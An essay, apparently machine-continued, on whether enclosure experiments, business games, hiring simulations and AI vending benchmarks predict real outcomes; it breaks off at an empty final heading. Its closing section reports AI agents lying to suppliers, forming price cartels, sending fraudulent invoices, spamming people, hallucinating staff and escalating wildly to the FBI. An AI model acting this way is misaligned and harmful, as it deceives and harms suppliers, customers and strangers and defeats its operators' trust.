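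Jiang, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing plant phenological changes based on drivers of spring phenology*, compared shifts in total days, rather than days per degree of warming, for 980 species. Flowering advanced by 1.7 days less in experiments than in observational studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and leafing advanced at least as much in experiments. This apparent agreement does not account for the amount of warming. The experiments warmed the spring by 1.8 degrees on average, compared with 1.2 degrees in the observational studies of flowering, so they took about 50% more warming to produce a similar or smaller shift in flowering.

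Degree-day arithmetic explains very little of this, since raising the warming from 1.2 to 1.8 degrees in the example above lowers the sensitivity by only about 5%. If flowering advanced by about six days on average in the observational studies, the experiments underpredicted the shift per degree by a factor of about two. This crude estimate comes from a different set of studies, so it doesn't correct the earlier factor of 8.5, but it suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the method.

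Jiang and colleagues also calculated how far each species should have shifted, given the degree-days that the warming added. Plants in experiments fell short of the calculated shift by about three days more than plants in observational studies. They think dry conditions on the heated plots are a likely reason, but they did not test this with soil moisture measurements. The explanation fits the findings of Ettinger and colleagues.

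### Grasslands sown at random

Ecologists who study biodiversity sow plots with different numbers of plant species, picked at random from a list. Plots with more species usually grow more, although each added species makes less difference than the one before. Critics have objected that natural grasslands don't form at random, and that experimenters keep their plots artificial by weeding out species they didn't sow. The benefit of diversity might depend on combinations of plants that don't exist outside the experiments.

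Ecologists have tested this objection on two of the largest and longest-running experiments, begun in 1994 at Cedar Creek in Minnesota and in 2002 at Jena in Germany. They compared the sown plots with other grasslands in the same regions on 12 properties, including plant height, leaf chemistry and how evenly the species were represented. They counted a plot as realistic if, in at least one year, its combination of properties fell within the range found in the other grasslands. By this standard, 77% of the plots at Cedar Creek were realistic, but only 28% of those at Jena.

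The ecologists then discarded the unrealistic plots and recalculated 12 relationships between the number of species and outcomes such as plant growth, soil carbon and the abundance of pollinators. Ten did not change significantly and the other two became more positive, so the benefit of diversity had not come from the unrealistic plots.

Some relationships did weaken, and four at Jena, all involving roots or soil, were no longer statistically significant. This was mostly because few of the realistic plots had very low diversity, which is where an extra species makes the most difference. Removing the unrealistic plots at Jena raised the smallest number of species in a plot from 1 to an average of 3.7. A meadow manager who will never have fewer than four species should therefore expect less benefit from adding one than the full experiment suggests.

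The result also depends on how the ecologists defined "realistic." When they compared the abundance of each species instead of general properties, only 2% of the Jena plots resembled the other German grasslands.

This tested the plants and not the setting. The ecologists did not show that more species lead to more growth in ordinary grasslands, where the relationship can be hard to see. At Cedar Creek, for example, fertilized plots had more growth and fewer species, so a single survey would suggest that diversity reduces growth. Yet as fertilizer reduced the number of species over the years, growth suffered too. An experiment can correctly identify a cause and still be a poor guide to which of two meadows will grow more, because the meadows differ in other ways.

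### Which results carry over

*Multiscale Experiments in Coastal Ecology* (Petersen, Kemp and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes effects of scale that also occur in nature from artifacts of enclosure. Depth matters in both a tank and a bay, so researchers who understand its effect can allow for it when they extrapolate. The algae that grow on a tank's walls are an artifact of enclosure, with no counterpart in open water. Whole-lake experiments have problems of scale too, because the lakes scientists experiment on tend to be far smaller than the ones they want to understand.

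Walls also stop water, nutrients and organisms from entering and leaving, and this matters more as time passes. In one set of tanks, Petersen and colleagues replaced 10% of the water each day with filtered water from an estuary. A researcher might use a sealed tank, which keeps all of its original water, to represent a bay that exchanges water with the sea at that rate. After one day, the bay still has 90% of its original water, so the tank represents it fairly well. The bay has 48% (0.9⁷) left after a week, and less than 1% after 49 days, the median length of an aquatic mesocosm experiment.

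An experiment can therefore mislead because it is too short to capture slow processes, as the nitrogen tests at Lake 227 were, or because it runs long enough in a closed container for the effects of isolation to accumulate. Schindler notes that mesocosm experiments rarely last more than a few weeks, and that those with suitable dimensions can accurately reproduce some early features of a lake's response. According to *Future Climate Scenarios for a Coastal Productive Planktonic Food Web*, mesocosms are suited to studying fast and medium-term responses in plankton, but generally cannot reveal long-term adaptation or evolution.

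Movement between habitats is a problem even when an experiment is long enough. *Mesocosms Reveal Ecological Surprises from Climate Change* explains that researchers can use birth and death rates measured in a tank to estimate a species' risk of extinction, but only if they assume that no animals arrive or leave. A species that is dying out in one pond may persist because more animals keep arriving from a nearby pond. To account for this, researchers need to know roughly how far the animals travel, and they often have to measure that in the field.

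Stewart, Dossena and colleagues (2013) reviewed more than 250 studies in *Mesocosm Experiments as a Tool for Ecological Climate-Change Research*. They found consistent effects on whole-system respiration, the combined rate at which all the organisms burn energy, but effects on communities of species often varied from case to case. Most of the enclosures contained no vertebrates except perhaps small fish and amphibians, so they could not show any effect that works through larger animals. Enclosures that give consistent results may still share a bias, but Stewart and colleagues also cite work in which enclosures reproduced some patterns from global surveys.

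These reviews, together with the limits that Spivak and colleagues set on their own result, suggest a rule of thumb that enclosures predict direct, fast and local effects well, but predict effects poorly when they are slow, indirect or dependent on movement in and out of the enclosure. The algae experiment fits this rule but barely tests it, because it included no slow or indirect effect. The bottle tests at Lake 227 are better evidence because they correctly showed what the algae lacked at the time but not what limited the bloom.

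The warming experiments are a counterexample to the rule. Heat seems to affect flowering directly, quickly and locally, yet the experiments predicted its effect badly. The rule could include a further condition, that the treatment must match the natural change, including its side effects. This is better than defending the rule by replying that the heaters also acted indirectly, by drying the soil, because a reply like that could explain away almost any failure after the fact. Ettinger and colleagues provide some support for the condition, since their estimate came close to the long-term records once they allowed for the actual temperature and the drier soil.

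The grassland experiments are harder to classify. They ran for more than a decade, and the relationships that lost significance at Jena involved roots and soil, where many changes are slow, which seems to fit the rule. But they lost significance mainly because too few plots had few species, and the relationships for roots and soil carbon at Cedar Creek remained significant. The experiments cannot show whether slow effects carry over to ordinary grasslands without a matching measurement there.

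The evidence for the rule is therefore thin, although the rule is still useful for deciding where to expect trouble. A proper test would need many pairs of matching experiments, with one experiment in each pair enclosed and the other natural. Before seeing the results, researchers would have to classify each outcome as direct or indirect and as fast or slow. They would then count how often the paired experiments agreed.

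## What business games predict about managers

Few management researchers have followed the players of a business game into their careers. Wolfe and Roberts (1992) knew of only two earlier studies that did so, including one of their own, when they wrote *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games*.

Researchers have also disagreed about what external validity means for a game. Norris (1986), in *External Validity of Business Games*, found three meanings in use: realism, where the game's market behaves like a real one; verisimilitude, where the game feels real to the players; and a correlation between success in the game and success in a business career. A game can have one without the others. Norris cites a designer who thought that part of a game sometimes has to be unrealistic for the whole to feel real, as in the theater. An employer choosing managers needs the correlation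 with career success.

The usual measure of that link is the validity coefficient, the correlation between score and outcome. A coefficient of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means that the score is no guide. To see what the values in between are worth, suppose we divide people into a top and a bottom half by test score, and again by outcome. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, the chance that someone in the top half on the test is also in the top half on the outcome is:

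chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

A coefficient of 0.25 gives 58%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 67%.

### Five years after the game

For *External Validation* (1981), Norris and Snyder mailed questionnaires to 100 business graduates who had played *The Executive Game* in a university course five years earlier. Fifty-four replied. The students had played in teams, and their instructor had graded them mainly on their company's final return on investment. Norris and Snyder sorted the game results into five ranks and compared them with the graduates' reported promotions, percentage salary increases, and number of levels below their chief executive. They found no significant differences between the ranks.

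Wolfe and Roberts thought the study's design might have hidden a real link between game results and career success. The game was simple, and a student's result depended on teammates. The number of levels between an employee and the chief executive also depends on the size of the company, so a junior employee of a small firm can look more successful than a senior manager at a large one.

Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, had 142 final-year students each run a company alone in a more complex game, *The Business Management Laboratory*. They played ten weekly rounds in industries of eight companies. Game results made up 55% of the course grade, so the students had good reason to try. Five years later, 82 of them answered questions about their careers.

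The table gives some of the correlations from this solo study. The researchers ranked the winner of each industry 1 and the loser 8, which made the correlations for the game negative. I have reversed their signs, so a positive number means that better players tended to have better careers.

| Predictor | Salary | Percentage rise in salary | Promotions | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game earnings | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
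| Overall game result | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Grades in major subject | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| All university grades | 0.15 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| English aptitude test | −0.03 | −0.40 | −0.25 | −0.01 |

Students who did better in the game went on to earn more and to be more satisfied with their jobs. The links with promotions and pay rises were weaker and not statistically significant. Wolfe and Roberts also used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the prediction. Grades in the major subject and English aptitude both predicted salary better than game earnings did, though, oddly, low English aptitude predicted success.

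For their 1992 study, Wolfe and Roberts used the same game but assigned 159 students at random to teams of four or five. Afterwards the players ranked their teammates on seven criteria, including leadership, influence on decisions and likely career success. The researchers followed 142 of the students for five years. All seven rankings correlated with the number of promotions, at 0.20 to 0.35. Five correlated with income, at 0.16 to 0.21, and none with job satisfaction.

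This team study compared players' careers with their teammates' opinions of them, not with the simulated company's profits, so it tested the teammates' judgment as much as the game. Teammates might have formed the same opinions while working on any demanding project, and no group did a different project for comparison. Promotions also depend on a boss's opinion, and people who impress their teammates may also impress their bosses whether or not they manage well. This could explain why the rankings predicted promotions better than they predicted income.

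### How far to trust a correlation of 0.25

The solo study found a correlation of 0.25 between the game and later salary among 82 people, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 0.44. The true link could therefore be almost zero or as strong as that of the best hiring tests.

Norris and Snyder's failure to find a link is compatible with the later solo study, although Norris thought the two conflicted. Their study would probably have missed a link even if one existed. If the true correlation were 0.25, a study of 54 people would find a statistically significant link only about 45% of the time. Team play lowers the chance further. If four teammates with unrelated abilities contribute equally to their company's result, each player's ability correlates with that result at only √(1/4) = 0.5. This would reduce a correlation of 0.25 to about 0.125, which a study of 54 people would detect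 about 15% of the time.

Grouping players can also make a link look stronger. Norris describes a 1976 experiment in which Wolfe had middle managers play a game in teams of three, putting managers with similar salary and promotion histories together. The teams' career scores correlated with their results at 0.75. But averaging over three similar people cancels out some of their individual differences. If a team's result is the average of what its members would achieve, and the members have identical career scores, then:

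team correlation = *r* / √(*r*² + (1 − *r*²)/3)

An individual correlation *r* of 0.55, still well above 0.25, is enough to produce a correlation of 0.75 for the teams. However, these managers had their careers before they played the game, so their experience may have helped them play well. The result therefore doesn't show that a game can pick out future managers among students.

Some figures in the solo study are also unreliable. The researchers give a response rate of 82.4%, but by their own count 82 of the 142 students responded, 25 did not, and 35 had moved and had no usable address. That is 77% of those they could reach, or 58% of the whole group. They also report that chance would produce the correlation of 0.267 between overall game result and salary less than once in a thousand times. With 82 people, chance would produce a correlation at least that large, in either direction, about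 15 times in a thousand, which is still significant by the usual standard.

The simple correlations seem safer to rely on than the reported shares of variation explained. Wolfe and Roberts report a regression in which major grades, English aptitude and game earnings together explained 38.2% of the variation in salary. The correlations in their tables imply roughly 10%, unless the regression used a different group of people. In the team study, the teammates' average ranking correlated with promotions at 0.32, so on its own it can explain only about 10% of the variation (0.32²), yet the paper reports 27%.

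Even those correlations need some caution, because Wolfe and Roberts tested so many. The solo study has 16 correlations between game results and careers, plus 32 for grades and aptitude. Chance alone would make two or three of these 48 significant at the 5% level. Better players did better on all four career measures, which is reassuring, but less so than 16 separate successes would be, because the four measures of game performance (earnings, two rates of return and an index that combines them) largely repeat one another.

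The graduates reported their own salaries. In the team study, Wolfe and Roberts checked these reports by asking graduates to recall their salary of a year earlier, and the answers correlated at 0.66 with what they had reported at the time. They admit that this tests memory as well as honesty, and that someone who exaggerated consistently would pass. Random errors in the salaries would weaken the correlation with game results, but if people who win games are also more inclined to exaggerate their pay, self-reports would make it too strong.

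### What the game adds to grades

Students with good grades tended to do well in the game. In the solo study, game earnings correlated with grades in the major subject at about 0.44, so an employer who has seen a graduate's grades already knows part of what the game would reveal. What matters to that employer is incremental prediction, the improvement from adding the game to the information already available. For two predictors, the share of the variation in the outcome that they explain together is:

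*R*² = (*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2 × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₁₂) / (1 − *r*₁₂²)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of each predictor with the outcome, and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Major grades alone explain about 6.5% of the variation in salary, and adding game earnings raises this to 8.8%. If an employer picks someone from the top half of predicted salaries, the chance that the person is also in the top half of actual salaries rises from about 58% to just under 60%. With only 82 people, an improvement this small could easily be due to chance.

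By the same arithmetic, grades add little for an employer who already has the game results. Game earnings also correlated more strongly with salary than overall university grades did, although the game took up about half of one course out of more than 40. The game might therefore be useful to an employer who cannot see grades or doesn't trust them, but it would add little for one who already has them. Similarly, a simulation of an AI agent is of little use if it cannot beat the naive baseline.

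Research on hiring has a larger example of the same effect. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) combined six common predictors of job performance, including interviews, integrity tests and tests of general mental ability. The combination had a validity of 0.61. Giving the ability test no weight lowered the validity only to 0.56, although they estimate that an ability test alone has a validity of 0.31. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix* also concludes that leaving out ability tests generally has little or no effect on validity.

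The solo study can't show whether the game itself helped students' careers, although Wolfe and Roberts concluded that it had a "quite remarkable" long-term impact on them. Every student played, so there was no comparison group, and the winners may have been more able from the start, as their grades suggest. How well a game predicts careers doesn't show how much it teaches. To find out whether playing improves careers, researchers would have to assign some students to the game and others to a different course, then follow both groups.

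### Noisy measures and narrow samples

A validity coefficient can be too low because the measurements are poor. Reliability is the extent to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. If errors in the test and the outcome are random, researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without them:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

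Assume that the salaries have a reliability of 0.66, the figure from the salary recall check, and that the game has a reliability of 0.5. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation of 0.25 then becomes 0.25 / √(0.66 × 0.5), or about 0.44. The 0.5 is a guess, though, and a game reliability of 0.8 would give about 0.34.

An employer should not expect to achieve either figure, because both estimate how well a perfectly reliable game would predict salary, and the actual game has errors. For a practical forecast, it makes sense to correct only for errors in the outcome, which gives 0.25 / √0.66, or about 0.31. This correction also widens the confidence interval, from 0.03–0.44 to about 0.04–0.55, so it does not strengthen the evidence.

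Some evidence suggests that good play is more than luck. *Validating Business Simulations* (Faria and Wellington, 2005) describes an experiment in which Green and Faria took the winning companies from 25 simulated industries of five companies each, moved each winner into a different industry, and reran all twelve rounds with everyone's original decisions. The winner came first again in 18 of the 25 cases, compared with the five expected by chance. Good decisions therefore tended to remain good against new opponents, although these opponents could not react to the newcomer. Because the experiment reused old decisions, it did not show whether the same students would do well again if they replayed the game from the start.

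A coefficient can also be too low because of restriction of range, which occurs when the people in a study differ less from one another on the test than the people an employer has to choose among. Suppose a test correlates with job performance at 0.40 among all applicants, and a company hires the half with the highest scores. It can only measure the performance of those it hired, whose scores now have a standard deviation just 0.60 times that of the applicants. If *u* is this ratio, the correlation among those hired is:

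*r*(hired) = *u* × *r* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*² × *r*²)

With *u* = 0.60, the correlation falls from 0.40 to about 0.25. The company might conclude that its test is poor, even though much of the test's benefit came from screening out the weakest applicants.

Nobody selected the students in the follow-up studies by their game results, so the studies avoided this direct form of restriction. But the students had all been admitted to a university and had reached the final year of a business degree. An employer who recruits from such classes can use the coefficient of 0.25 without adjustment. For an employer who recruits from the general public, the coefficient might be higher, because people there differ more in ability, or lower, because many of them would struggle with the rules.

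### Realistic markets and the people who play in them

Many researchers have tried to validate business games more quickly by checking whether the simulated market behaves like a real one. Faria and Wellington compared *COMPETE*, a marketing game Faria had helped to write, with a finding from PIMS, a long-running research program that collects data from more than 3,800 real businesses. PIMS data show that businesses with better products tend to be more profitable.

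In the game, 152 student companies sold a total of 451 product lines of large televisions, video editors and laser games. Across all the lines, quality correlated with return on investment at 0.576. Faria and Wellington had set 0.5 as the threshold for a strong relationship, so they concluded that the game matched the real pattern and that this supported its use in teaching.

Within each product, the relationship was weaker:

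| Product lines | Number | Correlation of quality with return on investment |
|---|---|---|
| All | 451 | 0.576 |
| Televisions | 152 | 0.470 |
| Laser games | 147 | 0.230 |
| Video editors | 152 | 0.119 |

Differences between products can make quality and returns correlate strongly overall, even when quality doesn't affect returns within any one product. Suppose every company's televisions have a quality score of about 80 and return 20%, while its laser games have a score of about 40 and return 5%. The correlation across all the product lines would be nearly perfect, but a company that improved its televisions might earn nothing extra.

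Faria and Wellington suggest that quality probably varies less within a product than across products, another case of restriction of range. This may explain part of the drop from 0.576 to 0.119. To explain all of it, the quality of video editors would have to vary only about a sixth as much as quality across all the product lines, and the researchers do not report how much it varied. They also point out that the overall figure is the right one to compare with PIMS, because PIMS compares businesses across industries. That is fair if the aim is to match PIMS, but the overall figure is less useful to a student deciding whether to spend more on improving a video editor.

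Even a perfect match would not show that the game can identify good managers. If all the players chose their product quality by rolling dice, companies with lucky rolls would have better products and, under the rules of the game, higher profits. The game would reproduce the pattern found in real companies, but its results would contain no information about the players. Comparing the game with real companies tests the designers' equations, whereas a validity coefficient tests whether differences between players persist outside the game. An unrealistic game might even predict careers quite well if it required the same abilities as management.

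A realistic market also does little good if the players misunderstand it. In *Business Games as Strategic Management Laboratories* (Wolfe and Castrogiovanni, 2006), 44 part-time MBA students ran companies that made television sets. Some competed in a simple, stable industry with one country, one product and perfect forecasts. Others faced six countries, two products, erratic growth and unreliable forecasts. A week after the game ended, very few could correctly say how complex and changeable their industry had been. Those in the simple industry most often thought it was complex.

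Many of their decisions were also poor. In the complex industry, only one company in ten chose the best strategy and carried it out correctly. Some teams tried to ship goods to countries where they had nobody to receive them, or to start factories without raw materials. Wolfe and Castrogiovanni concluded that players spend much of a game learning its rules, whereas real executives already know how to run their companies or employ people who do. A high score may therefore reflect quick learning of an unfamiliar system more than good business judgment, and the same may be true for an AI agent in a simulated business. Quick learning also helps in a career, which could be one reason game results predict salary at all.

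Wolfe and Castrogiovanni acknowledge that real managers also often misjudge their markets, and that their companies sometimes succeed anyway. They object only that if players don't notice that one market is more changeable than another, researchers cannot assume that the players made different decisions because of it. They recommend asking players what they perceived, and think games are better suited to studying how groups learn and choose leaders.

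### Job simulations used in hiring

Employers have much more evidence about simulations of particular jobs. In a work sample test, an applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a machine. In an assessment center, used mainly for managers, assessors rate candidates on several exercises, such as a group discussion or a meeting with an actor who plays a difficult employee. Assessment centers are the common hiring method most similar to a business game.

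A 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, for many years the standard reference, gave a validity of 0.54 for work samples and 0.37 for assessment centers. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered these estimates to 0.33 and 0.29 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. On the scale used above, an applicant in the top half on a work sample has a 61% chance of being in the top half of performers, down from 68% under the 1998 estimate.

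The new estimate for work samples comes from a more recent analysis of 54 studies. The average correlation with job performance was 0.26, or 0.33 after correction for unreliable measures of performance. The estimates for several other hiring methods fell mainly because earlier researchers had corrected too much for restriction of range. They had calculated the correction from studies of applicants, some of whom were rejected because of the test, and then applied it to all studies, even though about 80% of them tested people who already had the job.

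Those employees had usually been hired by another method, such as an interview, which restricts the range of test scores only indirectly. Sackett and colleagues calculated that if the old method correlates with the new test at 0.5 or less, and the company hired more than a tenth of its applicants, the standard deviation of the test scores stays at or above 90% of its original value. In the example above, this would lower the correlation from 0.40 to about 0.37, rather than to 0.25.

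Oh, Le and Roth replied that restriction can be substantial among current employees too. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can be, but only when the old and new methods correlate above about 0.70 and the company hired at most a tenth of its applicants. Sackett and colleagues found no correlations above about 0.50 between different types of hiring method, so their position seems stronger. They made no correction where they had no good basis for one, so some of their estimates may still be slightly low.

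In 2023 Sackett and colleagues raised the estimated correlation between assessment center scores and job performance from 0.29 to 0.33, the same as for work samples. They did so because new evidence suggested that bosses' ratings of managers have a reliability of only 0.46 rather than the 0.60 assumed before, not because assessment centers had become better at predicting. Correcting an observed correlation of about 0.22 for unreliable ratings gives 0.29 if the reliability is 0.60 and 0.33 if it is 0.46.

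The business game's 0.31, after correction for errors in the salaries, looks similar, but it is not enough to show that a game is as good as an assessment center. It comes from 82 people and measures how well the game predicted salary, while the figures for job simulations come from dozens of studies of job performance. However, predicting salaries five years ahead was harder than what was done in 53 of the 54 work sample studies, which tested current employees, whose performance their employers could measure at about the same time.

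Validity also varies widely between studies. For work samples, it falls between about 0.21 and 0.45 in the middle 80% of settings. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same planned questions, have a higher average of 0.42, but their range is 0.18 to 0.66. A company that designs its own simulation therefore cannot assume it will be as valid as the average one. Sackett and colleagues suggest that a cautious employer consider the lower end of the range as well as the average, and look for studies of similar jobs.

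How closely a test resembles the job seems to matter less than whether it requires the same knowledge. Written tests of job knowledge involve no simulation, yet their estimated validity is 0.40, higher than that of work samples. This holds only if the knowledge is relevant to the job. In the studies behind that estimate, tests written for the specific job had an average uncorrected correlation of 0.31 with performance. The average was 0.22 when irrelevant tests were included, such as a mechanical aptitude test for stenographers.

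Situational judgment tests, which describe a problem at work in writing and ask how to respond, reach a correlation of 0.26. *The validity of single-response situational judgment tests* (2025) reports a corrected correlation of 0.20 for a simpler version, mostly from studies where little was at stake for the people tested. These comparisons are rough because the tests were used for different jobs, but they don't support the idea that making a simulation more lifelike will by itself make it a much better predictor.

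A simulation may also bring out behavior that is unusual for the person. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they try their hardest, from typical performance, what they do over months of ordinary work. In the 1980s, the US Army had soldiers carry out tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer checked off each step. Most soldiers probably did their best for the short time someone was watching. Such a test can show that a soldier can fix a radio, but it is a weaker guide to how carefully they will work when nobody is checking.

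A test that predicts performance well may still not measure what its designers intended. Assessors usually rate candidates on competencies such as leadership or planning, which are supposed to be stable traits. In *Assessment centers do not measure competencies*, Dewberry (2024) argues that after 70 years of doubt, it is now clear that the ratings do not measure these traits. Breil (2026) found that combining the ratings into broader scores reduced the differences between samples only slightly, so doing this may not make the ratings much more consistent from one assessment center to another. An employer can still use an overall score to choose between two candidates if it has predicted performance in the past, but a low leadership rating is a poor reason to send the successful candidate on a leadership course.

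## Agents that run simulated businesses and real shops

Andon Labs, the company behind the vending test, also runs real shops with AI agents in charge. Its records are the closest thing AI research has to the studies that followed business students into their careers. But Andon Labs did not set out to run a controlled comparison, and the models, tools and amount of human help all changed between the simulation and the shops.

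### A simulated year with a vending machine

In the original test by Backlund and Petersson, the machine had twelve slots, half for small products and half for large ones. To buy stock, the agent had to email a wholesaler with the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reached a storeroom a few days later, and the agent then had to get them into the machine. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, roughly 20,000 words, so it had to rely on notes for anything older.

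The equation that simulates customers makes some skills more profitable than others. Suppose it gives a drink a reference price of $2, base sales of ten a day and an elasticity of −2, and the agent buys the drink for $1. At $2, the agent makes $10 a day. If it charges 10% too much, or $2.20, it sells eight and makes $9.60, so the mistake has little effect. If it instead keeps the price at $2 and bargains the supplier down to 60 cents, it makes $14. This fits what Andon Labs has seen in Vending-Bench 2, where the best models get good prices from suppliers and keep working steadily all year. Because supplier prices affect profit so much, an agent can also gain a lot by lying to suppliers.

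In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Each average comes from five or six runs. The leaderboard lists a spread of ±$1,074 for Astra and ±$2,094 for Opus 5, so the gap of about $4,300 between them is probably real. Claude Opus 4.7 finished only $245 behind Opus 5, far too little to tell them apart. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, about four times Astra's average.

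The first results, from February 2025, were much lower, though they aren't directly comparable because those runs stopped after 2,000 messages and the score included unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing and ended with $476.

Many of the bad runs began when the agent read a supplier's expected delivery date in an email and tried to restock that morning, before the goods had arrived. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have waited a few hours, but it decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another, o3-mini made the same mistake and later typed its commands as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so they had no effect. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these breakdowns, since across the models,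 the day sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day the memory filled up.

In Vending-Bench Arena, Andon Labs' competitive version of the benchmark, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, though it still lied to suppliers.

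Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behavior in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, better behavior in Opus 4.8, and worse behavior again in Fable 5. The naive baseline would have been wrong several times across these models. The simulation could therefore help predict conduct, but only if conduct in real businesses changes in the same way, and Andon Labs has no matching series of real shops to check that.

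### Claude's shop in the Anthropic office

In the spring of 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were real, but part of the supply chain was simulated. Andon Labs employees stocked the shelves and also played the wholesaler without telling the agent, and the agent's email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment.

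Those customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. It refused requests for harmful goods, but they talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others made similar requests. The agent priced the metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soda that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist.

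The agent gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. At that discount, a drink that costs the shop $2 and is priced at $2.50 would sell for $1.88. When an employee pointed out the problem, the agent announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

At the end of March, the agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic does not know what caused this behavior. The shop lost money overall, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent.

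The business did better in the second phase, according to Anthropic's second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025). Weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to New York and London. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and it had a customer database, a web browser, a way to collect payment before ordering, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was telling the agent to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer.

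Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. When the shopkeeper asked to treat a customer leniently, the chief executive agreed about eight times out of nine. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

Customers could still mislead both agents. An employee nearly got them to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. Another persuaded the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a colleague had won an election to run the company. Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try the old and new setups in their newsroom. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, the reporters talked the agent into giving away snacks and a PlayStation 5.

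It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions in the same period. The job also became easier because the customers, who were employees, had grown tired of asking for discounts.

### A store, a café and fifteen small companies

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. Luna chose the stock, dealt with vendors and hired two full-time workers, although Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay (Fortune, 2026). Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in a post, *On Running a Real Business*, that revenue was growing but that some customers came only because they were curious about the AI.

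Five months after the launch, $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and its revenue far below the cost of running the AI. A new store usually spends heavily before it sells much, so the $40,000 drop doesn't measure its normal trading loss. But the lack of customers is a bad sign for a store in a good location.

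The staff also made up for some of Luna's mistakes. In photos of the floor, Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. The same clerk sometimes ignored instructions that would have left the sales floor unattended. He told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager."

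In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone first had to remind Luna of the lateness policy it had written. People at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, run by an agent called Mona that uses Google's Gemini. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) put the café's sales at more than $5,700 in the first few weeks, with less than $5,000 of the original budget left. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026)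 adds that Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when nobody could let the driver in.

Make Me a Million-Bench, from December, did away with both the premises and the human helpers. Three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 and 77 hours for each business. All fifteen lost money. Adding up the figures that Andon Labs published for each business gives these totals:

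| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All three would have done better by leaving their $1,000 in the bank. That strategy fails in the vending simulation because of the daily fee. Fable 5.2 is well ahead if we rank the models by sales, but twelve sales in total are too few to establish a ranking. The low sales do suggest that the vending simulation leaves out a large part of business, which is finding customers. Its equation gives every product a base level of sales, which is reasonable for a vending machine on a busy street but much less so for a new store or website.

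An independent trial found similar problems. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and spammed them. Muse chose to stay idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

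### Which failures appear in both settings

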